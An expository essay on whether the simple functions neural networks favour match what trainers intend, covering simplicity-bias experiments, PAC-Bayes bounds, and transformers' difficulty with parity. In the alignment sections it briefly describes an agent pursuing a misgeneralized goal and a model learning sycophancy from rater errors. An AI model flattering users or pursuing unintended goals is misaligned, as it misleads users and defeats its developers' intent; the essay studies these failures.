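# Whether what is simple for a neural network matches what people intend it to learn

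## The question and the argument behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs with the right labels. People then use the network on new inputs and hope it will behave as they intended. The examples don't guarantee this, because many functions give the same outputs on every example but different outputs elsewhere. Many researchers think training tends to find a function that is, in some sense, simple. Whether that helps depends on how closely what is simple for a network matches what the people who built the training set wanted it to learn.

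### Two rules with a perfect score

Suppose someone trains a network to sort images into two classes. Every training image of class A shows a red triangle, and every training image of class B shows a blue square. The person then shows the network a blue triangle.

Colour and shape are both *cues*, properties of the input that predict the label, and each predicts it perfectly in this training set. The rules "go by colour" and "go by shape" therefore agree on every training image, but the colour rule puts the blue triangle in class B and the shape rule puts it in class A. Each rule is an *extension* of the trained behaviour, a way of continuing it to inputs outside the training set.

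There are other extensions too. If an image is nothing more than a colour and a shape, only four images are possible, and the training set fixes the label of two of them. The other two can each go either way, which makes four rules that fit:

| Rule | Red triangle | Blue square | Blue triangle | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | A | B | B | A |
| Go by shape | A | B | A | B |
| A if red or triangular | A | B | A | A |
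| A only if red and triangular | A | B | B | B |

Two of the four rules that fit put the blue triangle in class A and two put it in class B, so a vote among them is a tie. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves by counting that such a vote is tied for every unseen input. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs seen in training, exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the training data. For any unseen input, each label is the output of exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these functions, a share of 1/*k*. The toy case has *n* = 4, *k* = 2 and *m* = 2.

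In their example, an unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and for an input of 0, as many of them return 9 as return 0. One that returns 9 is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), in arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18. The product is zero at the three observed inputs and nonzero at the other sixteen.

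That function looks contrived, but statistical learning theory gives no reason to choose the straight lines over the family it belongs to. The theory favors small families of functions because a small family that fits a lot of data is unlikely to have done so by luck, and these two families are the same size. In this arithmetic there are 361 straight lines and 361 functions of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, including the contrived one.

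### What breaks the tie

A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one extension over others that fit equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995).

The bias comes partly from a neural network's architecture, the way its parts connect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a plain three-layer network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it sorted by location. A convolutional network could not have used that rule, even with the same training images, because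 it applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

A *prior* is one way to express an inductive bias numerically, by giving each function a probability before any data arrive. Suppose the prior in the toy case gives 40% to "go by colour", 10% to "go by shape" and 5% to each of the two compound rules in the table. The remaining 40% goes to rules that get some training image wrong. Training eliminates those rules, and the probabilities of the other four rise to about 67%, 17%, 8% and 8%. A learner with this prior then puts the blue triangle in class B with probability 75%. Colour is still four times as likely as shape, as it was before training, and a million more red triangles and blue squares would not change that ratio. A learner that started with equal weight on every function would stay at 50%.

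Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning the right bias from earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because guessing the next problem from past ones is itself a learning problem and the same count applies to it. They extend the point to evolution with a hypothetical infinite population of creatures whose built-in responses cover all possible functions evenly. For three days, selection removes every creature that answers wrongly. On the fourth day, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input, so some preference has to be there from the start. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this preference is implicit in deep learning, since nobody designed the training algorithm to have it.

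### Whose intention

The *intended generalization* is the extension that the people who built the training set would endorse, so it depends on their purpose. The blue triangle belongs in class A if they were making a game that teaches children shapes, but in class B if they were sorting paint samples that happened to come on cards of different outlines. Both groups could have produced identical image files. A network that answers "B" to the makers of the shape game therefore gives an answer they didn't intend, even though it fits the training data perfectly. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) similarly notes that if an object's shape and its background predict the labels equally well, the data "simply lacks the information to prefer one over the other".

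Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations about it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that "generalizing well" is not a property of a training set alone, because it depends on the target that someone chooses for the evaluation. Sometimes the builders have no target in mind. A person who never thought about blue triangles might accept either answer when asked, in which case neither answer departs from what was intended.

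A real experiment comes close to the toy case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded a software agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent usually went to the gem. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this a failure only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment in a simpler maze and found that changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the maze layouts, could change which object an agent preferred. The reward and the training procedure were the same each time, so they did not determine the agent's preference.

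The blue triangle is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it later receives. The usual check, testing the network on collected images held back from training, involves no such shift. The held-back images would be more red triangles and blue squares, so both rules would score 100% again and the ambiguity would stay hidden. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes how features that predicted the label in training can become irrelevant or misleading once the inputs change. In the shape game, colour is irrelevant if the new shapes are all green, and misleading if the triangles are blue.

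### The hopeful argument

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, including in situations nobody tested. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that standard tests cannot assure this, because two networks can do equally well in training and generalize differently. One reply to the fear that behaviour outside training could be anything at all is that networks tend to learn simple solutions. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has written that "if anything the simplicity prior seems like good news for alignment". In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against inferring an AI's likely goals from the number of possible ones, and hold that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way people want.

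Laid out in full, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Networks favour simple functions.
2. What is simple for a network is simple for people.
3. The behaviour people intend is the simplest one that fits the training data.

If all three hold, training tends to yield the intended behaviour.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this argument to language models. Developers train these models partly on human ratings of their answers, and the ratings contain mistakes. The hope is that the ratings are close enough to what people value for the intended behaviour to be the simplest way to fit them. The model would then, in effect, correct its raters' errors.

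An earlier forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, gives a more colourful example, in which someone asks a future voice assistant for a story. The assistant could copy one from the internet, or it could kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts that it would copy one, because explicit instructions for copying take far fewer characters. The post's author then concedes that in a language where "tell me a story" is already a single instruction, the same four words can lead to either action, so the difference in length disappears.

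That concession matters for the whole argument, which uses "simple" in two senses. The claim about what networks favour concerns what is simple for a network, while the claim about intended behaviour is appealing because people find what they want natural and easy to state. The argument therefore needs the premise that the two kinds of simplicity coincide. One could avoid that premise by asserting directly that the intended behaviour is the simplest *for the network*, but then its simplicity to people would no longer count as support, and someone would have to measure how simple it is for the network.

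Researchers could refute the claim that networks favour simple functions by fixing a measure of simplicity, training many networks, and finding that they learn complicated functions about as often as the number of such functions would suggest. They must fix the measure beforehand because, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, any prior can pass for a simplicity bias if one devises a code that gives short names to whatever the prior makes likely. The claim would then be true by definition, and no one could use it to predict what a network will do with blue triangles. The strength of the preference also matters. If the intended rule is only slightly simpler than its nearest rival, a network with a weak preference will often learn the rival.

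A pair of rules that both fit the data would refute the claim that networks and people share a notion of simplicity if people found one rule simpler and networks reliably learned the other. The argument needs networks and people to agree only on which of the rules that fit is simplest. In the toy case, they could disagree because "triangle" and "red" are each one word to a person, but a network receives a grid of numbers that gives the colour of each point directly and the shape only through the relations among many points. If such mismatches turned out to be common, networks might still learn the intended rule for some other reason, but simplicity would no longer be a ground for expecting them to.

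The claim that intended behaviour is the simplest fit can fail in two ways. First, the training set may leave out the cases that would separate the intended rule from a simpler one. In the toy case, this happens if someone wants "A only if red and triangular" but supplies no blue triangles or red squares. Second, the labels may be systematically wrong. Harris and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. If human raters tend to reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that accounts for many of the ratings. The intended behaviour, honest answers, fits the data worse, so a stronger preference for simplicity would not help.

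Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, are optimistic about this premise. Working on image generators, they accept that networks can represent many models that behave badly outside training, and propose that the good one can be identified by its simplicity. Teney and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, are more guarded. They argue that a preference for simplicity assumes that the processes behind real-world data are simple, and that the theoretical results in its favour make it a good bet on average, though it may still be a bad one for a particular task. Sterkenburg and colleagues go further and find no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data. They are discussing new data from the same source as the training set, where the right answers are not in dispute,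 whereas for an input from outside that source, such as a blue triangle, somebody also has to say what the right answer is.

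## Evidence that networks favour simple functions

The hopeful argument starts from the premise that networks favour simple functions. One way to test this before any training is to give a network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many millions of times. If every function were equally likely, most of the recorded functions would be complicated, because there are far more complicated functions than simple ones.

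### From random weights to functions

Each setting of the weights determines one function, but many settings give the same function. Suppose a network labels an input "A" if its output is a positive number and "B" otherwise. A small change to one weight will usually change the outputs slightly but leave every label the same. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the relation between weights and functions the *parameter-function map* in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

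This map turns a random choice of weights into a random choice of function. *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, compute the function *f*. It is a prior, like the one in the colour and shape example. If every function had the same *P*(*f*), the vote on each unseen input would be tied again.

Valle Pérez and colleagues took an upper limit on *P*(*f*) from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe an object:

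*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the complexity of *f*, ideally its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces *f*. No method can compute that in general, so researchers use an estimate, typically based on how well a compression algorithm can shrink the list of the function's outputs. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network and the estimate, but not on *f*. The constant *a* sets how fast the limit falls as complexity rises, and *b* shifts the limit for all functions together. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so a function of 30 bits has a limit about a thousand times lower than a function of 20 bits.

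The limit holds because a function that comes up often has a short description. One such description gives the procedure that turns weights into functions, then a code word for the function, with the shortest code words going to the most common functions. A function that comes up once in a thousand draws needs a code word of only about ten bits. The procedure must also be short, and for a network it is, because it only has to read the weights, put them in place and evaluate every input.

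The bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. A network that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it, and so would one that almost never produced some particular simple function. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that any given map is biased. It only constrains what a bias would look like, so researchers have to count how often a network produces different functions to find out whether it is biased.

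They counted how often each function appeared in a small network that takes seven bits (each 0 or 1) and returns one. Seven bits make 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 such lists, about 3 × 10^38. In ten billion random draws, some functions appeared repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. All of the common ones had outputs that compressed well. The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89 and the *r*-th most common has 1/*r* of that. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the curve spans about 39 orders of magnitude in probability.

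The compression estimate, called Lempel-Ziv complexity, counts the new chunks that a compressor has to store as it reads through the 128 answers. Several other measures of simplicity gave similar results. The estimate is defined without reference to the network, so the result isn't true by definition.

### Weakening the preference on purpose

A bias in untrained networks might have little to do with why trained ones work. Earlier studies couldn't settle this because they had no good way to change the bias and see what happened to performance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a way to do this using networks built from tanh units, which have an S-shaped response. Raising the typical size of the starting weights in a deep tanh network makes small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, until similar inputs get unrelated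 outputs and the preference for simple functions weakens. The size of the starting weights makes hardly any difference to the preference in networks built from ReLU units, another common type, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

The main experiment again used functions of seven bits, this time with a ten-layer network. Mingard and colleagues drew the starting weights from a bell curve and compared standard deviations of 1 and 8. At 1, the network's prior resembles that of a ReLU network, so it can stand in for ordinary practice. They chose 8, an artificial setting, to weaken the bias toward simple functions.

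The researchers picked a target function, trained the network on its answers for 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all 64 right, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target. The training half leaves 64 answers open, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit it. A learner that picked one of these functions at random, each with equal probability, got about half the test answers wrong, which is chance level.

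The scale-1 network made far fewer errors than the scale-8 network on simple targets. The gap narrowed as targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex ones. Since the two networks had the same architecture, training method and data, the difference is hard to attribute to anything except the starting weights and the prior that comes with them.

In a second experiment with a training set of 100 inputs, Mingard and colleagues set a maximum complexity and discarded any learned function above it. The unbiased learner's errors rose steadily as they raised the maximum beyond the target's complexity, because a higher maximum allowed more wrong functions. The maximum hardly affected the scale-1 network's errors, because that network rarely learned complicated functions anyway. In 10,000 runs, it never produced a function that fit the training data and had an estimated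 Lempel-Ziv complexity much above 70, while the scale-8 network never produced one much below 70.

### Why a huge preference can still be too weak

The scale-8 network strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. It still generalizes badly, because the average function has a probability of only about 3 × 10^−39. Each of the simplest functions therefore has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14, or roughly one in 30 trillion draws. Each complicated function is even less likely, but there are so many of them that a draw nearly always produces one.

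There are about 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*, because *K* bits allow 2^*K* different descriptions. If each function has a probability of about 2^−*K*, their total weight is 2^*K* × 2^−*K* = 1, whatever *K* is. The last column of the table shows the effect of a slightly weaker preference, with each function's probability proportional to 2^(−0.9*K*).

| Complexity *K* | Number of functions | Probability of each | Weight of the group | Weight of the group under the weaker preference |
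|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^10 | 2^−10 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 2^50 | 2^−50 | 1 | 32 |
| 100 | 2^100 | 2^−100 | 1 | 1,024 |

(These are relative weights, which become probabilities when divided by their sum.) Reducing the exponent by a tenth makes the group at 100 bits about 500 times as heavy as the group at 10 bits. When Mingard and colleagues sampled the scale-1 network, they found that the total was nearly the same at every level of complexity. For scale 8, the total was heavily weighted towards complicated functions, and training did not overcome that.

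The premise that networks favour simple functions is too loose to explain good generalization, because both networks satisfy it and one of them generalizes badly. The preference has to be strong enough that the probability of a function falls about as fast as the number of functions grows with complexity.

Mingard and colleagues tested this account by using the prior to predict what trained networks would learn. A function that is wrong on a fraction *ε* of all inputs fits *m* random training examples with a probability of about (1 − *ε*)^*m*. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has roughly a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. For each level of complexity, they calculated this probability from the most accurate functions and multiplied it by the network's prior for that level. The results matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that the trained networks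 learned, at both weight scales and for several sizes of training set. The probability of fitting the examples is the same for both networks, so the prior accounts for the difference between them.

This account is less certain for larger problems. The same team trained networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. Larger starting weights and more layers again led to more errors. When the team scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. These results resemble the seven-bit ones, but the systems were too big for the full calculation, so the case for the same explanation rests on that resemblance.

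### Answers simpler than the truth

In the 2025 study, the function that the scale-1 network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the scale-8 network typically learned functions more complex than the target. These errors may be the study's most important result for the question of what people intend.

The halving rule makes the first result unsurprising. Suppose some function fits the same 64 training answers as the target but is ten bits simpler. Random weights are then about a thousand times as likely to compute it as to compute the target. Both functions fit the training data perfectly, so the data can't correct this bias. The simpler function's mistakes are all on the half of the inputs that the network has not seen.

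The target function in these experiments represents the intended generalization. A strong preference for simplicity brought the network much closer to the target than a weak one did, which supports the hopeful argument. But the network also tended to learn a function simpler than the target. In the toy case, a person who wanted "A only if red and triangular" could get "go by colour" instead, if that rule is simpler for the network. Larger training sets bring the learned function's complexity closer to the target's, provided they contain examples on which the two rules differ.

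Mingard and colleagues could not make the preference for simple functions much stronger than it is at scale 1, so they didn't test what happens beyond that point. They note that too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to find.

### Whether training behaves like a random draw

Apart from the runs with trained networks, the evidence so far concerns random weights, but useful networks aren't built by drawing random weights until some fit the data. They are usually trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and slightly changes each weight to reduce the error on them. This method could add its own bias towards some functions.

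Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two procedures directly. They trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, and stopped as soon as it classified them all correctly. They treated its list of answers on 100 test digits as the function it had learned. There are 2^100 possible lists, about 10^30. They repeated the training a million times and counted how often each list appeared.

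For comparison, they needed the probability of each list among random weights that fit all 10,000 training digits. Such weights are far too rare to find by trial and error, so they sampled from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of how a randomly weighted network behaves as its layers become infinitely wide. The two methods had 913 lists in common, which made up 97.70% of the results of gradient training and 99.96% of the results of random sampling. A few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the results of either method, and for the common lists the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

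Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement with several variants of gradient descent, and with other networks that classified pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data. They explain this by the sizes of the regions in weight space that produce each function. If one function's region is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, gradient descent from a random starting point is much more likely to end in the larger one. They call this argument heuristic, and it should work only where the sizes differ enormously.

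They tested that condition by giving 20% of the training digits random labels, which makes the differences in size much smaller. The lists that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the random-sampling results, but only 24.3% of the gradient-training results. Gradient training was finding many worse functions that random sampling almost never produced, and its average test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for random sampling. The agreement therefore seems to depend on data that suit the network's prior, and real training sets can contain many wrong labels.

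Details of the training procedure also matter somewhat. With one common variant of gradient descent, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error on the digits from 1.13% to 2.67%, and raising the learning rate fourfold brought it back to 2.14%. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) distinguish between why networks generalize at all and how to make them generalize a bit better, and they place such effects in the second category. In support, they point out that Gaussian processes, which involve no gradient training, do nearly as well as trained networks on standard tasks. They also cite evidence on the other side, such as a proof that gradient descent on certain linear models converges to the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

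The optimizer's biases may matter more in large language models. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from these biases, beyond the simplicity bias of the untrained network. Nobody could run the million-fold comparison on a model of that size. Even for digits it was feasible only with two classes and a test set of about 100, since doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples required.

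A further limit matters more for alignment. The comparison treats two networks as identical if they agree on the 100 test images, which came from the same collection of digits as the training images. Gradient training and random sampling could match perfectly by this standard and still differ in how often they produce a network that classifies a blue triangle by colour.

### The missing proof

A network's preference for simple functions is not in itself a reason to expect those functions to be accurate. Sterkenburg and colleagues found no theorem that supplies such a reason, and they criticize the 2025 study, among other accounts.

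Classical learning theory has a proof, but it concerns *classes* of functions. The *capacity* of a class is, roughly, how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough training data, training error reliably indicates the error on new data for every function in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. This guarantee is tighter when the capacity is lower, but it doesn't depend on how simple the individual functions are. A class of five very complicated functions has a low capacity, so the guarantee applies. It doesn't apply to the class of curves sin(*αx*), which has infinite capacity even though each curve takes only a single number to specify.

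Large networks fall outside this theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues point to a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and others, in which standard image networks fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. A class of functions that can fit random labels is not simple in the classical sense. On the newer accounts, therefore, the class is complex but training selects a simple member of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, the newer accounts appeal to simplicity where the classical theory had a theorem.

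This affects what one can conclude from the first premise of the hopeful argument, but not the premise itself. The premise rests on counts of the functions that random and trained networks compute, and those counts don't depend on any such theorem.

The best reply uses a theorem from what is known as PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"), which Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to networks in 2018. It starts from a prior over functions and needs no limit on the size of the class. Suppose a learner picks among the functions that fit the training set in proportion to their prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of training set, its expected error *ε* on new data satisfies

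−ln(1 − *ε*) ≤ [ln(1/*P*(*S*)) + ln(2*m*/*δ*)] / (*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of training examples and *P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit them. For a network, *P*(*S*) is the chance that random weights get every training label right.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and *δ* is 5%. If the prior gives every function equal probability, *P*(*S*) is 2^−10,000 and the theorem limits the error to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If the prior suits the data better and *P*(*S*) is 2^−1,000, the limit falls to about 7%. For convolutional networks trained on 10,000 real images sorted into two classes, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated limits of 13.4% for digits, 17.5% for clothing and 48.5% for colour photographs. The actual errors were 2.3%, 7.1% and 32.0%. The limits are loose, but they put the three tasks in the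 right order and, as expected, rise when more of the labels are random.

This theorem applies to the kind of learner in question, and it explains how a network that could fit random labels can still do well on sensible ones. One weakness of this reply is that the theorem applies to gradient training only if gradient training selects functions roughly as random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a sign that it may not. When they set the spread of the random weights to match what they measured in trained networks, the theorem's limits on error rose above 50% and became useless.

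The theorem also doesn't mention simplicity. A prior that favoured convoluted functions would have the same guarantee on data that suited it. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about a related family of bounds, which are useful only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. They regard that as an assumption about the learning problem. This seems right, although researchers can check the assumption by estimating *P*(*S*) for a given training set. Nobody has proved that *P*(*S*) should be large for the tasks people care about.

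There is some evidence that common datasets are simple in a relevant way. Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that the digit images vary along only about 15 dimensions, although each has 784 pixels. They also say that a bias towards simplicity would probably hurt performance on more random data. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation may be that people collect and sort data in ways that leave a simple pattern to find. If so, the success of simple functions on standard datasets is weaker evidence that they would succeed on inputs nobody collected or sorted.

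Even a complete proof of this kind would not cover the cases that worry alignment researchers. Both the classical theorem and the PAC-Bayes theorem assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, so neither bounds the error on blue triangles.

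## What counts as simple for a program, a network and a person

The experiments on random and trained networks mostly measured simplicity by compression. Researchers also use the word for several other properties, and a function can have some of these without the others. What is simple for a network could therefore match what is simple for a person in one sense but not in another.

### Six properties with one name

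| Measure | A function is simple if |
|---|---|
| Program length (Kolmogorov complexity) | a short program computes it |
| Compressibility | a compression algorithm can shrink the list of its outputs |
| Sensitivity | changing one part of the input rarely changes the output |
| Frequency | the output varies slowly as the input varies |
| Ease of learning | a given learner gets it right after few examples or little training |
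| Degeneracy | the weights that compute it can vary a lot without much effect on the output |

Compressed size can greatly overestimate the length of the shortest program that produces the data, though it can't greatly underestimate it. A short program prints the first million digits of pi, but ordinary compression software finds no pattern in them it can use.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured frequency by running two-input networks on a 64 × 64 grid of points and treating the outputs as a picture. They broke the picture down into waves and averaged their frequencies, giving more weight to waves with larger amplitudes. They also scored the same pictures by compressibility. The two scores rose and fell together across their random networks, so for many purposes the choice between them makes little difference.

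For functions of bits, sensitivity and frequency are almost the same thing. Any such function is a weighted sum of *parities*, which take the place of the waves. The parity of a set of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. If the function's outputs are +1 and −1, its average sensitivity (the number of single-bit changes that alter the output, averaged over all inputs) equals the average number of bits in its parities, weighted by the squares of their coefficients. Hahn and Rofin (2024) use this identity in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* to connect research on sensitivity with research on frequency.

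Unlike the other measures, ease of learning depends on the learner as well as the function. A method called prequential coding can express it in bits, but the number is still specific to that learner.

Degeneracy comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Suppose a network has one weight *w* and its error is *w*², so the best value is 0. To keep the error below a small tolerance *ε*, the weight has to stay within *ε*^(1/2) of 0. If the error is *w*⁴ instead, the weight only has to stay within *ε*^(1/4) of 0. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first range a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are called *learning coefficients*. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution in this sense, and a weight that has no effect on the error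 adds nothing to the coefficient.

In a classical model where every parameter matters separately, the coefficient is half the number of parameters. This doesn't hold for neural networks, whose coefficients depend on the data as well as the function. Nobody has established a general link between these coefficients and program length. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* makes the related point that a function implemented by a great many programs is simple in a way that the length of the shortest one doesn't measure.

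### The language a program is written in

Program length depends on the programming language, as the example of the voice assistant showed.

The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at separately in the 1960s. Let *K*_U(*f*) be the length of the shortest program for *f* in language U, and *K*_V(*f*) the length in language V. If both languages are general-purpose, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *f*,

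*K*_U(*f*) ≤ *K*_V(*f*) + *c*

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in language U. Putting the interpreter in front of any V program gives a U program for the same function, and *c* is the length of the interpreter. Swapping the languages gives a second constant, *c*′, for translation in the other direction.

Neither constant depends on *f*, so they hardly matter for very complex functions. If the constants are 10,000 bits, a function that takes ten million bits to describe in one language takes nearly the same number in the other. But the theorem is much less useful for comparing two short rules. If *f* has a shorter description than *g* in one language, it is certain to have a shorter one in the other only if the difference is more than *c* + *c*′, which is 2,000 bits for interpreters of 1,000 bits each. "Go by colour" and "go by shape" probably differ by far less than that in any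 reasonable language, and even a ten-bit difference can be decisive.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in 1955. He called an object *grue* if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not examined before that date is blue.

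"Grue" seems contrived because its definition includes a date, but Goodman showed that this depends on which words are treated as basic. He introduced a second word, *bleen*, which swaps the two colours. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the word whose definition needs a date: an object is green if it is grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before then. Goodman concluded that logic alone gives no reason to favour "green", and that people favour it because they have a long record of using such words in successful predictions. A neural network needn't share that record.

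Whether the choice of language matters in practice depends on whether the learner gets corrected. A learner with two possible labels can give each rule a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the rule's length in bits and the weights add up to at most 1. It predicts by weighted vote, then sees the right answer and eliminates the rules that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the rules that voted for the wrong label held at least half of it. The true rule is never eliminated and keeps its weight of 2^(−*K*), so the learner can make at most *K* mistakes. A language that makes the true rule 1,000 bits longer raises that limit by 1,000, which is small compared with a million predictions.

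This argument does not help with inputs that never come with an answer, which are the inputs that matter for the hopeful argument. In the toy example, the original odds between colour and shape, which came from the language, determine what happens to the blue triangle.

### Parity and majority

With seven bits, as before, *parity* is true when the number of 1s is odd, and *majority* is true when there are more 1s than 0s. Both have very short programs, which add up the bits and then check whether the total is odd (for parity) or more than 3 (for majority).

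Flipping any of the seven bits always changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of 7, the highest possible. Flipping one bit changes the majority only when the vote is close. Of the 128 inputs, 70 have three or four 1s, and each of these has four bits whose flip changes the result. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore 70 × 4 / 128, or about 2.19. A third function, which just returns the first bit, has an average sensitivity of 1.

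| Function of seven bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs on which no single flip changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 7 | 0 of 128 |
| Majority | 2.19 | 58 of 128 |
| First bit | 1 | 0 of 128 |

Parity also compresses well. When its 128 answers are listed in counting order, the second half of the list is the first half with every answer flipped. Once the list has two entries, a compressor can repeatedly double its length by copying two earlier stretches, so 12 copies complete the list. A bias towards compressible lists would favour parity, while a bias towards low sensitivity would work against it. The upper limit on *P*(*f*) is compatible with either bias.

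Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have trouble learning parity, while older recurrent networks, which read the input one symbol at a time, learn it easily. Hahn and Rofin offer an explanation. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. In a long input of *n* bits, any one bit usually has only a small effect on an average, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. To make every bit count, the network has to magnify tiny differences, which it can do in a normalization step that divides by a number close to zero. A small change to the weights then changes that number a lot and ruins the calculation.

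Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable for long inputs. If a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, even a tiny random change to its weights produces an expected squared error of about 1 once the inputs are long enough. A network that always output zero would have the same error. They also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Fragility grew with input length in the networks trained on parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and barely grew in those trained on majority or first bit.

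In another experiment, closer to the question of extensions, they trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Across all 1,024 inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially with few training examples. This matches what Mingard and colleagues found with compressibility.

The difficulty of parity largely disappears if much the same transformer architecture outputs intermediate results instead of answering in one go. Hahn and Rofin had a transformer output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low. The fragility also stayed low, even for inputs of around 300 bits.

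These theorems concern very long inputs and the shape of the error around a solution, so they don't directly describe training. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at all input lengths, but that two layers are enough. It also constructs a four-layer version without the unrealistic features of earlier designs. Deeper transformers can therefore represent parity, but the weights that do so are very hard to find.

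In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights will with probability 1 have some inputs on which flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. A function picked at random has such an input only about 63% of the time. Parity has none, because every flip changes its answer, so at those lengths the weights that compute it take up zero volume in the space of possible weights.

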